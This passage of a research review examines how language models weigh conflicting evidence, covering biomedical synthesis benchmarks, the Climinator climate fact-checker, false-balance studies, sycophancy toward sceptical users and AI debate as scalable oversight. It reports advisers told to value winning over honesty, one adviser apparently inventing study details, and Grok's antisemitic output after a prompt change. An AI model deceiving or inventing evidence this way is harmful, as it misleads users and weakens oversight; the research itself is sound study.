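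A tally of papers is also wrong when several of them report the same data. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented disputes and varied whether the reports came from independent observations. This shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol instead always sided with the source that had the better record. Qwen3.8-27B could identify the source with the better record 99.5% of the time but did not use this information when choosing, since swapping the two sources' records did not change its choices.

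The system in *Too much evidence, too little time* displays evidence better than a tally does because it shows contradictions and ranks those between well-designed studies as more important. A doctor can then see that a finding is disputed and whether the dispute involves good trials.

### Comparison with systematic reviews

Systematic reviews are a stronger reference than conclusions drawn from four abstracts, because reviewers read the full studies and assess their quality. Polzak and colleagues took 284 conclusions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international network that specialises in such reviews. They gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion, as full articles where these were freely available and as abstracts otherwise. The models had to classify each outcome as higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or classify the effect as uncertain or the data as insufficient.

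The most accurate model, DeepSeek V3, matched 62.4% of the conclusions, and GPT-4.1 matched 60.4%. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study individually supported the review's answer, but only 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models do not question studies as experts do. However, they used DeepSeek V3 to judge which answer each study supported, so how the questions were grouped partly reflects how well that model reads single studies. This probably exaggerates the difference for DeepSeek V3, but not necessarily for other models.

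In one case, two trials tested whether drainage after surgery prevents lymphocysts, which are pockets of fluid. One trial had mixed results, and the other found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 called the evidence conflicting and the effect uncertain. Resolving the conflict required combining the trials' data, which the Cochrane authors had done, finding no significant difference overall. None of the 24 models gave that answer.

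Polzak and colleagues also asked the models to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence before answering. This did not help consistently, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which AI agents also had to find the studies themselves. The agents searched the web through a filter that blocked Cochrane reviews and anything published after the review used to grade the answer. A model grader split each answer into separate facts and compared them with that review. This time, the F1 score combined the share of the answer's facts that the review supported with the share of the review's conclusions that the answer covered.

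The best of the eight systems in the main test scored 0.337. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model tested later, scored 0.411, still far below the 0.95 that the reviews' own conclusions scored. The measure is strict, because a true statement counts against an answer if the review does not support it. OpenEvidence, tested without the filter, scored 0.522, and about half of its answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

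Jung and colleagues examined 20 of the agents' logs and found synthesis errors in 18, but errors in finding or selecting sources in only six. Some agents overstated evidence described as very uncertain in the review, and others gave effect sizes that weren't in any of their sources.

Before weighing studies, reviewers also have to decide which ones to include. A review of whether continuing antidepressants prevents relapse has to exclude trials with the wrong patients or comparison, even if they test the same drugs. Xie, Su and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSyn*, used 422 published meta-analyses to build a test of this selection process. They found that retrieving more of the right articles did not always lead to a better selection.

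### When hedging is the right answer

Zhang and colleagues fail any answer that declines to choose a side in a substantive conflict, "even if scientifically defensible". This rule is too strict for a real assistant, which is right to decline when the studies are about equally strong or all too weak to support a conclusion. Rat studies conflict on the question about ANP and renin, and a careful reader of the abstracts might well want to see the full papers before choosing.

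Systematic reviews often end in uncertainty too. One Cochrane question was whether daily coronavirus tests for pupils and staff led to more or fewer infections than ten days of isolation. The only study found no significant difference in symptomatic infections, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". According to the review, the effect was uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the margin of error was wide. The model had the full article but mentioned neither problem. A school that relied on its answer might think the two policies were equally safe, which the study could not show.

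Hedging is wrong when it hides that one side's evidence is clearly stronger, even if a measure that rewards balance would accept it. In another conflict, a randomised trial disagreed with preliminary evidence, and the comparison often appeared in models' answers only as a limitation, not as a basis for deciding between the two. A good answer would give the trial's result first and then explain why the earlier evidence differed.

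The two benchmarks seem to contradict each other, since the models in one hedged too much and those in the other rarely chose "uncertain effect". The format may explain part of this, because avoiding a choice is easier in free text than in a list of five options. The individual cases also suggest that models hedge when studies visibly disagree, as with the lymphocysts, but follow a single clear result even from a weak study, as with the school tests. Nobody has tested this directly.

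An assistant could also state how likely a conclusion is instead of choosing or declining to choose. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in certain cancer cells, and up to 16 results from related experiments. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But the models' stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time, and shifted too much after single results.

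A much smaller model that Igoe and colleagues trained on real outcomes gave more accurate probabilities than either of the large ones. But when they left one field out of the training, the model lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones in that field. It had apparently learned which evidence matters in particular fields rather than how to weigh evidence in general.

The order of the evidence can also affect the answer. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six small models 920 health questions, each with one correct and one incorrect web page. Accuracy averaged 82.5% when the correct page came first and 71.4% when it came second. Swapping the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model. The sources were web pages, not research papers, but a developer could run the same check on any system by asking each question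 twice, changing the order of the studies the second time, and could consider hedging any answer that changes.

### Searching papers for contradictions

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ContraCrow, a system built on PaperQA2 that searches the wider literature for conflicts instead of starting with conflicting studies side by side. ContraCrow extracts the claims from a paper, searches for evidence on each one and rates on an 11-point scale how strongly other papers contradict it. In 93 randomly chosen biology papers, it found an average of 2.34 contradicted claims per paper. One paper reported that colorectal cancer patients with more of the protein LEF1 lived longer, while a study published a year later found the opposite.

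Experts who checked 100 of these claims agreed with 70% of ContraCrow's verdicts, which leaves about 1.64 contradictions per paper. They could see its reasoning, which may have swayed them. When experts judged claims from the same passages without seeing that reasoning, they agreed with one another 75.5% of the time and with ContraCrow 60.4% of the time. Experts were no more likely to confirm the claims it rated highest than those it rated just above the threshold. ContraCrow dates from 2024, and a current model might do better.

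A contradiction between two papers does not show which claim is wrong, or even that the papers are in dispute. One claim was that a protein called GBP occurs only in the fluid inside certain human cells. Later studies also found it in other parts of the cell, so the claim was out of date, like the overturned findings about cuprates.

Two findings also conflict only if the experiments are comparable. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested this with a puzzle about 12 invented laboratories, some of which had accidentally swapped every increase and decrease in their records. Pairs of laboratories had run the same experiment, so comparing their results gave clues about whose records were swapped. The best solution fitted 23 of the 24 clues. Another solution fitted 22 but made the results look more like expected biology.

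When Zeevi and colleagues stated the clues as plain logic, Claude Opus 5 found the best solution in 96% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 90%. With the same clues written as laboratory reports, those rates fell to 27% and 65%, and Claude usually chose a rival solution that fit expected biology better. When they removed that advantage, Claude's rate rose to 79% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 77%, though the second increase could be due to chance. Preferring the rival was not clearly bad science, since the rival agreed with expected biology in 15 to 21 more reports and lost by only one clue. But the same preference could lead an assistant to dismiss a sound study because its result is surprising.

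## Climate claims: advocates, a mediator and false balance

The biomedical conflicts were hard to resolve partly because the studies really disagreed. The evidence overwhelmingly shows that humans are warming the climate, so an assistant that presents competing views on that question risks false balance. *Automated fact-checking of climate claims with large language models* (Leippold, Vaghefi and colleagues, 2025) describes Climinator, a fact-checking system that combines both safeguards. Several AI advocates judge a claim from different curated documents, and an AI mediator settles their disagreements. In tests, its verdicts nearly always matched those of climate fact-checkers, even after the researchers added an advocate for climate science denial. But the underlying model had probably already learned the consensus, so the tests show little about how well the system weighs evidence.

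### How Climinator checks a claim

A 2024 preprint of the study, *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models*, explains the process and reports the tests. A language model first splits the claim into parts. Four advocates then judge the claim, each retrieving evidence from its own collection and giving a verdict with reasons. One uses the latest reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Another uses documents from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather and climate agency. The other two use collections of climate scientists' articles, called AbsCC and S1000.

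If the advocates agree, the mediator combines their verdicts into one. If they disagree, it asks them follow-up questions. Each advocate then considers all the answers and may change its verdict, and the mediator either decides or starts another round.

One claim, from a 2020 *Guardian* article, was that the Amazon is near a tipping point at which it would switch from rainforest to savannah. The IPCC advocate and the two advocates using scientists' articles largely supported it. The WMO advocate confirmed only that the region is drying, because its documents contained nothing on a tipping point. The mediator rated the claim "mostly accurate", added that the timing was uncertain, and did not treat the WMO advocate's narrower answer as a disagreement.

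Climate Feedback, a website where scientists assess climate claims in the media, had rated the same claim "imprecise". Its reviewers compared the article with the study it reported on, which did not show that the change was imminent. When the researchers entered a longer version of the claim, Climinator kept its verdict but noted that its evidence did not fully support the figure of 40% of the forest being at risk. The study's lead author had told Climate Feedback that the statement did not in itself misrepresent the work, so the two verdicts differ less than their labels do. Climinator also checked something different, namely whether its documents supported the general idea, which does not establish whether a news article describes a particular study correctly.

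### Agreement with fact-checkers

Leippold and colleagues tested the system on 170 claims from Climate Feedback. The website uses twelve verdicts, which they merged into seven, then five, and finally two, "correct" and "incorrect". The table shows how often each system agreed with the website, excluding claims where the system found too little information to decide.

| System | Claims judged | Seven verdicts | Five verdicts | Two verdicts |
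|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climinator | 170 | 62.9% | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| IPCC advocate alone | 163 | 62.0% | 63.8% | 95.7% |
| S1000 advocate alone | 152 | 56.6% | 58.6% | 92.1% |
| WMO advocate alone | 127 | 54.3% | 56.7% | 92.1% |
| AbsCC advocate alone | 158 | 50.6% | 57.0% | 89.9% |
| GPT-4 without documents | 167 | 49.7% | 52.1% | 95.8% |

The 97.1% is less impressive than it looks. The published figures imply that 156 of the 170 claims counted as incorrect, so a program that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 92%. The 14 correct claims are more informative. Climinator recognised 12 of them, and GPT-4 recognised eight of the 13 it judged.

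The finer scales show a larger gap between Climinator and GPT-4, but the IPCC advocate alone did almost as well as the full system. Combining the advocates mainly helped Climinator reach a verdict on every claim. Adding GPT-4 as a fifth advocate didn't help.

The choice of collection mattered more. With seven possible verdicts, the AbsCC advocate was barely better than GPT-4 without documents, while the IPCC advocate was 12 points better, probably because the IPCC has already weighed the studies against one another. A model that retrieves individual articles has to do this itself, and models did it poorly on the biomedical conflicts.

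The second test used 163 claims from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts common arguments against climate science. Many of the claims are vague, such as "We are heading into an ice age". Climinator gave the expected verdict on 98.8% of them and GPT-4 on 84.1%. Most of the gap arose because GPT-4 gave no verdict on 19 claims, which counted as errors. It gave the expected verdict on 95.1% of the claims it judged.

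Skeptical Science doesn't assign verdicts, so the researchers had GPT-4 choose them based on the website's explanations. Climinator's one wrong verdict shows how much can depend on this step. The claim was that the climate scientist James Hansen's 1988 prediction was wrong. Hansen had forecast more warming than occurred, because his climate model was more sensitive to carbon dioxide than scientists now think the climate is. GPT-4 labelled the claim "incorrect", while Climinator rated it "mostly accurate" but lacking context. Skeptical Science's explanation and Climinator's both included the point that the forecast was too high.

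GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform alone. *Building CLIMINATOR to Combat Misinformation in a Changing Climate*, a post by the developers, reports that the later GPT-4o relied on generic statements or incomplete references when it checked detailed claims, but gives no figures.

### An advocate for climate science denial

The mediator asked no follow-up questions in either test. Leippold and colleagues attribute this to the overwhelming agreement among climate scientists, which all the advocates' documents reflected. To provoke a debate, they added an advocate that used two reports from the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC). Despite its name, the NIPCC is part of the organised denial movement, not a scientific body like the IPCC. Its reports are not peer-reviewed and are distributed by the Heartland Institute,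 an American political organisation.

The researchers also rewrote the mediator's instructions, telling it only to mediate between the advocates and not to rely on its own knowledge. They then reran the Climate Feedback claims in two versions, one with the denial advocate added to the original four and one with only the denial and IPCC advocates.

| System | Incorrect | Correct | Follow-up needed | No verdict | Agreement with Climate Feedback |
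|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial advocate alone | 57 | 81 | 0 | 32 | 31.2% |
| Original Climinator | 155 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 97.1% |
| Four advocates and denial, round 1 | 136 | 7 | 25 | 2 | 83.5% |
| Four advocates and denial, round 2 | 154 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 95.3% |
| IPCC against denial, round 1 | 98 | 6 | 64 | 0 | 58.2% |
| IPCC against denial, round 2 | 156 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 95.3% |

The published first-round counts for the IPCC-against-denial version add up to only 168 of the 170 claims. In both versions, the mediator reached a verdict on every claim by the end of the second round. Eight final verdicts differed from Climate Feedback's with the denial advocate, compared with five without it.

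The researchers took a third set of 81 claims from the summary of one of the NIPCC reports, which the denial advocate draws on. One claim was that droughts have not become more frequent or intense, and that rising carbon dioxide lets plants use water more efficiently. After a second round, Climinator rejected the part about drought and accepted the part about plants, with the caveat that more efficient plants do not fully make up for worse droughts. Judging the parts separately was useful because a single verdict of "false" would have denied something true and given a sceptical reader a reason to distrust the rest.

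Over the whole set, Climinator rated 46 claims incorrect, 11 mostly accurate and two fully correct. It gave the others verdicts in between, such as "unsupported" or "misleading".

### Weighing evidence or knowing the answer

Leippold and colleagues conclude that the debate reliably converges on the scientific consensus. With four advocates against one, the mediator could have reached that consensus by siding with the majority. A version with one advocate on each side had no majority to side with, and it reached almost the same verdicts. This is the best evidence that the mediator weighed the arguments, but there are at least two other explanations for the result.

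One problem is that the mediator's model had already learned the answers in training. Collins and colleagues, who built the fringe physics chatbots, point out that models tend to give mainstream answers on technical subjects because mainstream views dominate the internet. GPT-4's verdicts matched Climate Feedback's on 160 of the 170 claims without any documents, and the verdicts after the two debates matched on 162. If the mediator also ran on GPT-4, as seems likely, it could have reached nearly the same result without using either advocate's arguments. Instructing it to set its own knowledge aside might not have prevented this, because the model uses that knowledge to judge which argument is stronger.

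The other explanation is that the denial advocate was a weak opponent. It rejected 57 of the 170 claims itself and gave no verdict on 32, so it defended fewer than half of them. It did even worse on the 81 claims from the NIPCC's own summary, rating none fully correct and finding too little information to judge 58. The researchers take this as a sign that climate scepticism is unsound, but the search may equally have failed to find the relevant passages, since the WMO advocate often gave no verdict either. A skilled human advocate for denial would have defended those claims.

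Climinator accepted some of the NIPCC's claims, so it wasn't rejecting everything from that source. But the effect of carbon dioxide on plants is also mainstream science, and a model that simply repeated the consensus would have accepted it too. One could test whether the mediator weighs evidence or relies on memory by using questions on which the evidence has changed since the model's training. If it relies on memory, it should keep the old view instead of following the new studies.

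The reason for the convergence matters a great deal if developers want to use the same design for a question like what causes superconductivity in cuprates, where there is no consensus for the model to have learned. It makes little difference to someone who only wants to know whether a climate claim is true.

### How two-sided answers affect readers

Climinator gives its users a verdict, but an assistant that sets out both sides leaves readers to weigh them, so the objection about false balance applies. Most readers can't assess climate research themselves, so they rely on what experts think. If an answer gives each side one paragraph, they may infer that experts are about evenly divided. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) cites surveys in which about 97% of climate scientists and of relevant papers support the view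 that humans are warming the planet. Two equal paragraphs would give the other 3% half of the space, even if every sentence had an accurate citation. People who want to delay action on climate change only need the public to think that scientists still disagree.

The obvious remedy is to tell readers how many experts are on each side. Koehler tested this under conditions that should have made distortion unlikely. All participants saw exactly how many experts held each view. Some also saw one comment from each side, and knew how the researcher had chosen the comments.

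In three experiments on films, participants saw how many critics had given each film a positive, mixed or negative review, then estimated its average score out of 100. Some also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews. These readers distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them. The effect sizes (*d*, the gap between group averages in standard deviations) were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect was largest in the experiment where participants had to rate each excerpt and so had to read it. In that experiment, those who read excerpts estimated the good films at 84 on average, compared with 89 for those who saw only the counts, while the two groups' estimates for the divisive films were nearly equal.

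The fourth experiment, with 393 participants, was closer to a policy debate and used a panel of economists' opinions on four statements. On one, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed. On another, about the minimum wage, the panel was split 38% to 36%. Adding a comment from each side made readers perceive less agreement among the economists on the two statements with a strong consensus, and made little difference on the other two. Readers were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the high-consensus statements to guide government policy. The effect on perceived agreement was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in ratings that other factors did not explain.

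Koehler chose films and economics, topics far from climate change, partly because few participants would have strong opinions about them. *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) tested climate change directly. In three experiments, people read contrarian statements either alone or paired with the views of climate scientists. Both presentations lowered readers' estimates of the share of experts who agreed, whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. Pairing a false claim with a correct one was therefore not enough to undo its effect.

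### Stating the weight of evidence

A weight-of-evidence statement tells readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. When participants in Imundo and Rapp's study read such a statement after the contrarian arguments, the damage disappeared, and both their perception of consensus and their belief in climate change rose. Rapp says in Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) that these statements matter because people often lack the time or skills to evaluate the information themselves.

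This seems to contradict Koehler, whose participants had exact counts but still underestimated the consensus. The comparison groups explain much of the difference. Koehler compared readers who saw counts and comments with readers who saw only counts, which measures how much the comments distort readers' judgment even when they know the weight of evidence. Imundo and Rapp tested whether adding a statement makes up for the harm done by contrarian claims. A statement can more than make up for that harm and still work less well than it would without the contrarian claims.

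*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* pools 43 experiments that tested messages about the scientific consensus on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Reading one message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the facts by only 0.12.

An assistant could also convey the weight of evidence through the number of speakers, for example by displaying the verdicts of four mainstream advocates and one dissenter. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) found no evidence that this protects people from the influence of science denial. In three experiments, 887 participants, mostly university students, watched a mock television discussion about a vaccine for an invented disease. The panel had either three science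 advocates and three vaccine deniers, or five advocates and one denier. In some versions an advocate rebutted the denier's arguments, and in others the advocates stayed silent. The second and third experiments also tested a short warning, shown in advance, that explained false balance.

The discussion made people less favourable to the vaccine. The table shows how much each remedy reduced the damage in the second and third experiments. The figures are partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors.

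| Remedy | Attitude | Intention to vaccinate | Confidence in the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five advocates to one denier | 0.001, 0.005 | under 0.001, 0.006 | 0.004, 0.002 |
| Warning about false balance | 0.019, 0.003 | 0.037, 0.018 | 0.027, 0.022 |
| Rebuttal by an advocate | 0.059, 0.116 | 0.078, 0.129 | 0.108, 0.154 |

Outnumbering the deniers had no significant effect in either experiment, although about 80% of participants could recall exactly how many people had been on each side. The warning had a small effect, significant in five of the six comparisons. Rebuttal helped most, by a wide margin. People may not respond to a chatbot's answer as students do to a video, but the results suggest that an assistant that mentions a fringe view should explain what is wrong with it, because saying how many people hold the view is probably not enough.

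### The case for a single consensus answer

Another way to avoid false balance is to leave out the fringe view altogether. In *Consensus machines* (The Climate Brink, 2025), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather sees public benefits in language models doing something close to this. People who doubt vaccines can soon find a page that agrees with them among a search engine's results, whereas a language model gives them a single answer, usually the mainstream one. Training makes common and consistent answers more likely, later training narrows the options further, and retrieval moves the answer towards the sources it finds. Hausfather argues that this could bring expert views to a wider audience and restore some of the common ground people had when many of them watched the same evening news.

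This depends on the companies that build the models. Hausfather's main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 the company added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok was soon producing antisemitic posts. Hausfather finds this somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that tilting a model has side effects that will make it less attractive to businesses. But a company might learn to tilt a model on one subject without making its other answers worse, and people might then choose the model that shares their views. The fringe physics chatbots were convincing on their chosen subjects with only ten papers each and a set of instructions.

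Even an honest model makes errors in the consensus harder to correct. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades before new evidence persuaded them, and a model trained on their papers would have called it a fringe theory. Hausfather acknowledges that rare or newly emerging answers get less weight by default. Correct new findings and crank theories are both rare at first, so a model can't easily tell them apart by how often they appear.

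Leaving out a weak argument can also make people trust the assistant less. Someone who has read that carbon dioxide is good for plants, and gets an answer about drought that never mentions it, may suspect that the assistant is hiding something. They also won't learn why the argument fails. Schmid and colleagues argue that an unscientific view in the media is a problem when it gets more weight than the evidence justifies, not simply because it appears. Koehler makes the related point that norms of balance may matter more than ever when people can choose news that confirms what they already think.

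Stating the consensus could put off the people it is meant to persuade, since people sometimes react against a message that feels like pressure. Researchers have worried about this especially among American conservatives. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found that consensus messages had a small positive effect on climate attitudes overall. This is somewhat reassuring about the average reader, but the average can hide a group that reacts badly.

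On a question as settled as the cause of global warming, the evidence favours stating the consensus and its strength, then presenting the main objection and rebutting it. This takes more space than a bare verdict, but it gives a doubtful reader something to check. The format would be wrong for the biomedical conflicts, where confidently rebutting the minority view would often be unjustified.

### Sceptical users

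A model that states the consensus when asked neutrally might retreat from it when the user expresses doubt. Models tend to agree with their users, so on a settled question they could describe the consensus as one view among several. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, July 2026) tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The experiment kept the questions the same while varying the user's remarks from neutral to strongly sceptical, and produced 135,000 single replies.

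None of the three models moved towards false balance in these replies. On climate change, Llama used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. In paired comparisons, a separate AI judge rated Llama's answer to the sceptical user more assertive 63.6% of the time, so the difference was partly in substance. Qwen's answers became somewhat more assertive but softer in tone, and Mistral's hardly changed.

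Mistral's steadiness may not have been a strength. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but at most 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral largely failed to register the user's doubt, rather than registering it and holding firm.

The results were less reassuring on vaccines, where Llama's rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. Results also differed in longer conversations. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, Llama corrected myths more firmly (up 0.50) but stated facts less firmly (down 0.38), so its average assertiveness score fell only from 2.63 to 2.54. Qwen's score fell by 0.22, and Mistral, which had not reacted to just one sceptical remark, became more assertive.

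These models are much smaller than the ones behind the main chatbots, and most of the measurements counted phrases, which is a rough guide to an answer's content. The questions were also settled, unlike the debates on which GPT-5's research agent took the side that the question favoured. A model may well follow the user unless it has learned a clear consensus.

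## COVID-19 claims: two AIs argue before human judges

Climinator used a language model to weigh the arguments and give the reader a verdict, but in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people weigh the arguments themselves. The participants judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after a conversation with one. But the researchers made the single adviser argue for the wrong answer about half the time. Their data suggest that an adviser that was right about 70% of the time would have helped people as much as the debate did.

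### Debate as a form of supervision

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. A person who can't check a diagnosis may still notice when one expert catches another in a mistake. The proposal assumes it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, the debater with the correct answer has an advantage, and training AI systems to win debates should also make them more truthful. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that whether people are good enough judges was an open question from the start.

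Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single assigned answer. Many early tests used reading comprehension questions about a text that only the advisers could see. In one, AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates between models trained to be persuasive, and 54% of the time without a debate, Quanta Magazine reports. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves. Part of the benefit therefore comes from giving judges evidence they could not otherwise see.

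### The experiment

Rahman and colleagues took their claims from a collection that fact-checkers had checked against journal articles. They kept 121 for which both "true" and "false" seemed plausible and a person's existing beliefs might affect the answer. These included the claims that pregnant women with the virus are at increased risk of severe illness and that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital.

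The researchers chose 68 judges from a survey of 650 Americans. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic, and the other half were sceptics who believed that people had made the virus and that vaccines or masks did not work.

Each judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them after each round. In a consultancy, one copy argued for a side chosen at random. After either kind of session, the judge answered again. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind, each lasting about 11 minutes.

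The advisers could cite web pages that the researchers had collected, including accurate pages for the true side and misinformation for the false side. The judges couldn't open any of these pages. The advisers' instructions included the line "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". The experiment tested competing views as a safeguard without also restricting the sources to reliable ones.

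### Accuracy and confidence

The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after each kind of session.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Judges were about 10 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, though the sceptics' gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). The difference between the two groups was not significant either (p = 0.13), so it is uncertain whether debate helped one group more than the other.

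The two groups began with nearly the same accuracy. Doubts about vaccines apparently have little effect on how people judge questions such as whether men or women produce more antibodies. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can overcome strong convictions than the choice of judges suggests.

Mainstream judges did better with debate than with consultancy almost entirely because they abandoned correct answers less often. They switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, and from wrong to right in about 15% of both.

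The researchers also used the Brier score to measure how well the judges' confidence matched their accuracy. It is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A judge who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower is better. The judges scored about 0.27 beforehand, 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always claiming to be 50% sure would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence was only slightly more informative than that after debate, and it was misleading after consultancy.

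Part of debate's advantage may come from differences between the judges. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were probably more careful readers. They don't seem to have known more about COVID-19, since their accuracy before hearing any arguments was about the same as in the consultancies, but careful reading would only help once the arguments began.

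### Good and bad debates

One published transcript is about the true claim that most people who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies. The adviser arguing against it cited a study in which 94% of patients had higher antibody levels than uninfected people, but stressed that some patients had no detectable antibodies. The other adviser replied that the 94% figure showed that most patients do make them, which was all the claim required. The judge, who had marked the claim false, changed the answer to true. The judge couldn't open the study, but the debate worked as intended because one adviser showed that the other's own evidence supported the claim.

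Another claim, which the answer key marks as false, was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. The adviser defending the claim cited a British blood service, which had found enough antibodies for a trial in the plasma of 43% of male donors and 29% of female donors. The other adviser replied that women's antibodies last longer. The judge noticed that this did not contradict the claim, and switched from false to true with 78% confidence. The study counts this as an error, but the verdict was reasonable given the arguments, and the evidence raises some doubt about the answer key.

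A judge can also question a single adviser, but hears only that adviser's side. In a consultancy with an AI judge, an adviser working without web sources wrongly argued that men had taken precautions against the virus as often as women. When the judge asked about the studies it had mentioned, the adviser gave sample sizes of over 2,000 and over 3,000. Asked about other factors that might explain the results, it said the studies had accounted for them. The adviser may well have invented these details, and there was no opponent to challenge them.

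### How reliable a single adviser would have to be

Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned the adviser in consultancy to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They had a good reason, because debate also includes one right and one wrong adviser, but nobody would deliberately use an assistant that picks its answers at random. A person choosing between a debate and an ordinary chatbot needs to know how the debate compares with an adviser that is usually right. The researchers did not calculate this, but their consultancy results allow an estimate.

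| Adviser's side | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Combining the first two rows, judges were right in 183 of 218 sessions with a correct adviser, or 83.9%. Combining the last two, they were right in 86 of 230 sessions with a wrong adviser, or 37.4%. If an adviser is right in a share *r* of cases, the expected accuracy of the judges is

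0.839*r* + 0.374(1 − *r*).

Setting this equal to debate's 0.701 gives *r* = (0.701 − 0.374) / (0.839 − 0.374), or about 0.70. An adviser that was right 70% of the time would match debate, and one that was right 90% of the time would bring judges to about 79% accuracy. The break-even point is about 74% for mainstream judges and 63% for sceptics. All these figures are imprecise. Even if every session were independent, sampling error alone would put the overall break-even point between just under 60% and just over 80%.

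The calculation assumes that people would trust a reliable adviser as much as these judges trusted an unreliable one. They would probably trust it more once they had seen it get things right, but this would hardly change the break-even point. A person who always copies the adviser's answer is right as often as the adviser, so an adviser that is right 70% of the time would still match the debate. If people trusted the adviser less than these judges did, it would have to be right more often.

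The wrong advisers in the experiment were wrong on randomly chosen claims, including easy ones. A real chatbot tends to be wrong on difficult questions, which its users are also less able to judge, so its break-even point may be somewhat higher.

A current chatbot is probably right more than 70% of the time about claims that scientists settled years ago, so a debate would probably lower accuracy on those claims. Debate is more useful when people don't know how reliable the adviser is, or when it may have a reason to mislead them. The fringe physics chatbots, for instance, were wrong about nearly everything on their topics, and an opponent citing mainstream papers would have given readers some warning.

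### Explanations for both sides

An assistant can also show both sides without a debate by writing one explanation of why a claim is true and another of why it is false. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Eighty people in five groups of 16 judged 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, aiming to fool readers.

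One group received no help. The others received ten Wikipedia passages, a single explanation with the model's verdict, explanations for both sides, or the passages together with the single explanation. The model wrote its explanations from the same passages, and its verdict was correct for 78% of the claims. The table gives the percentage of claims that people judged correctly, split by whether the model's verdict was right.

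| Help given | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| One explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and one explanation | 87 | 43 |

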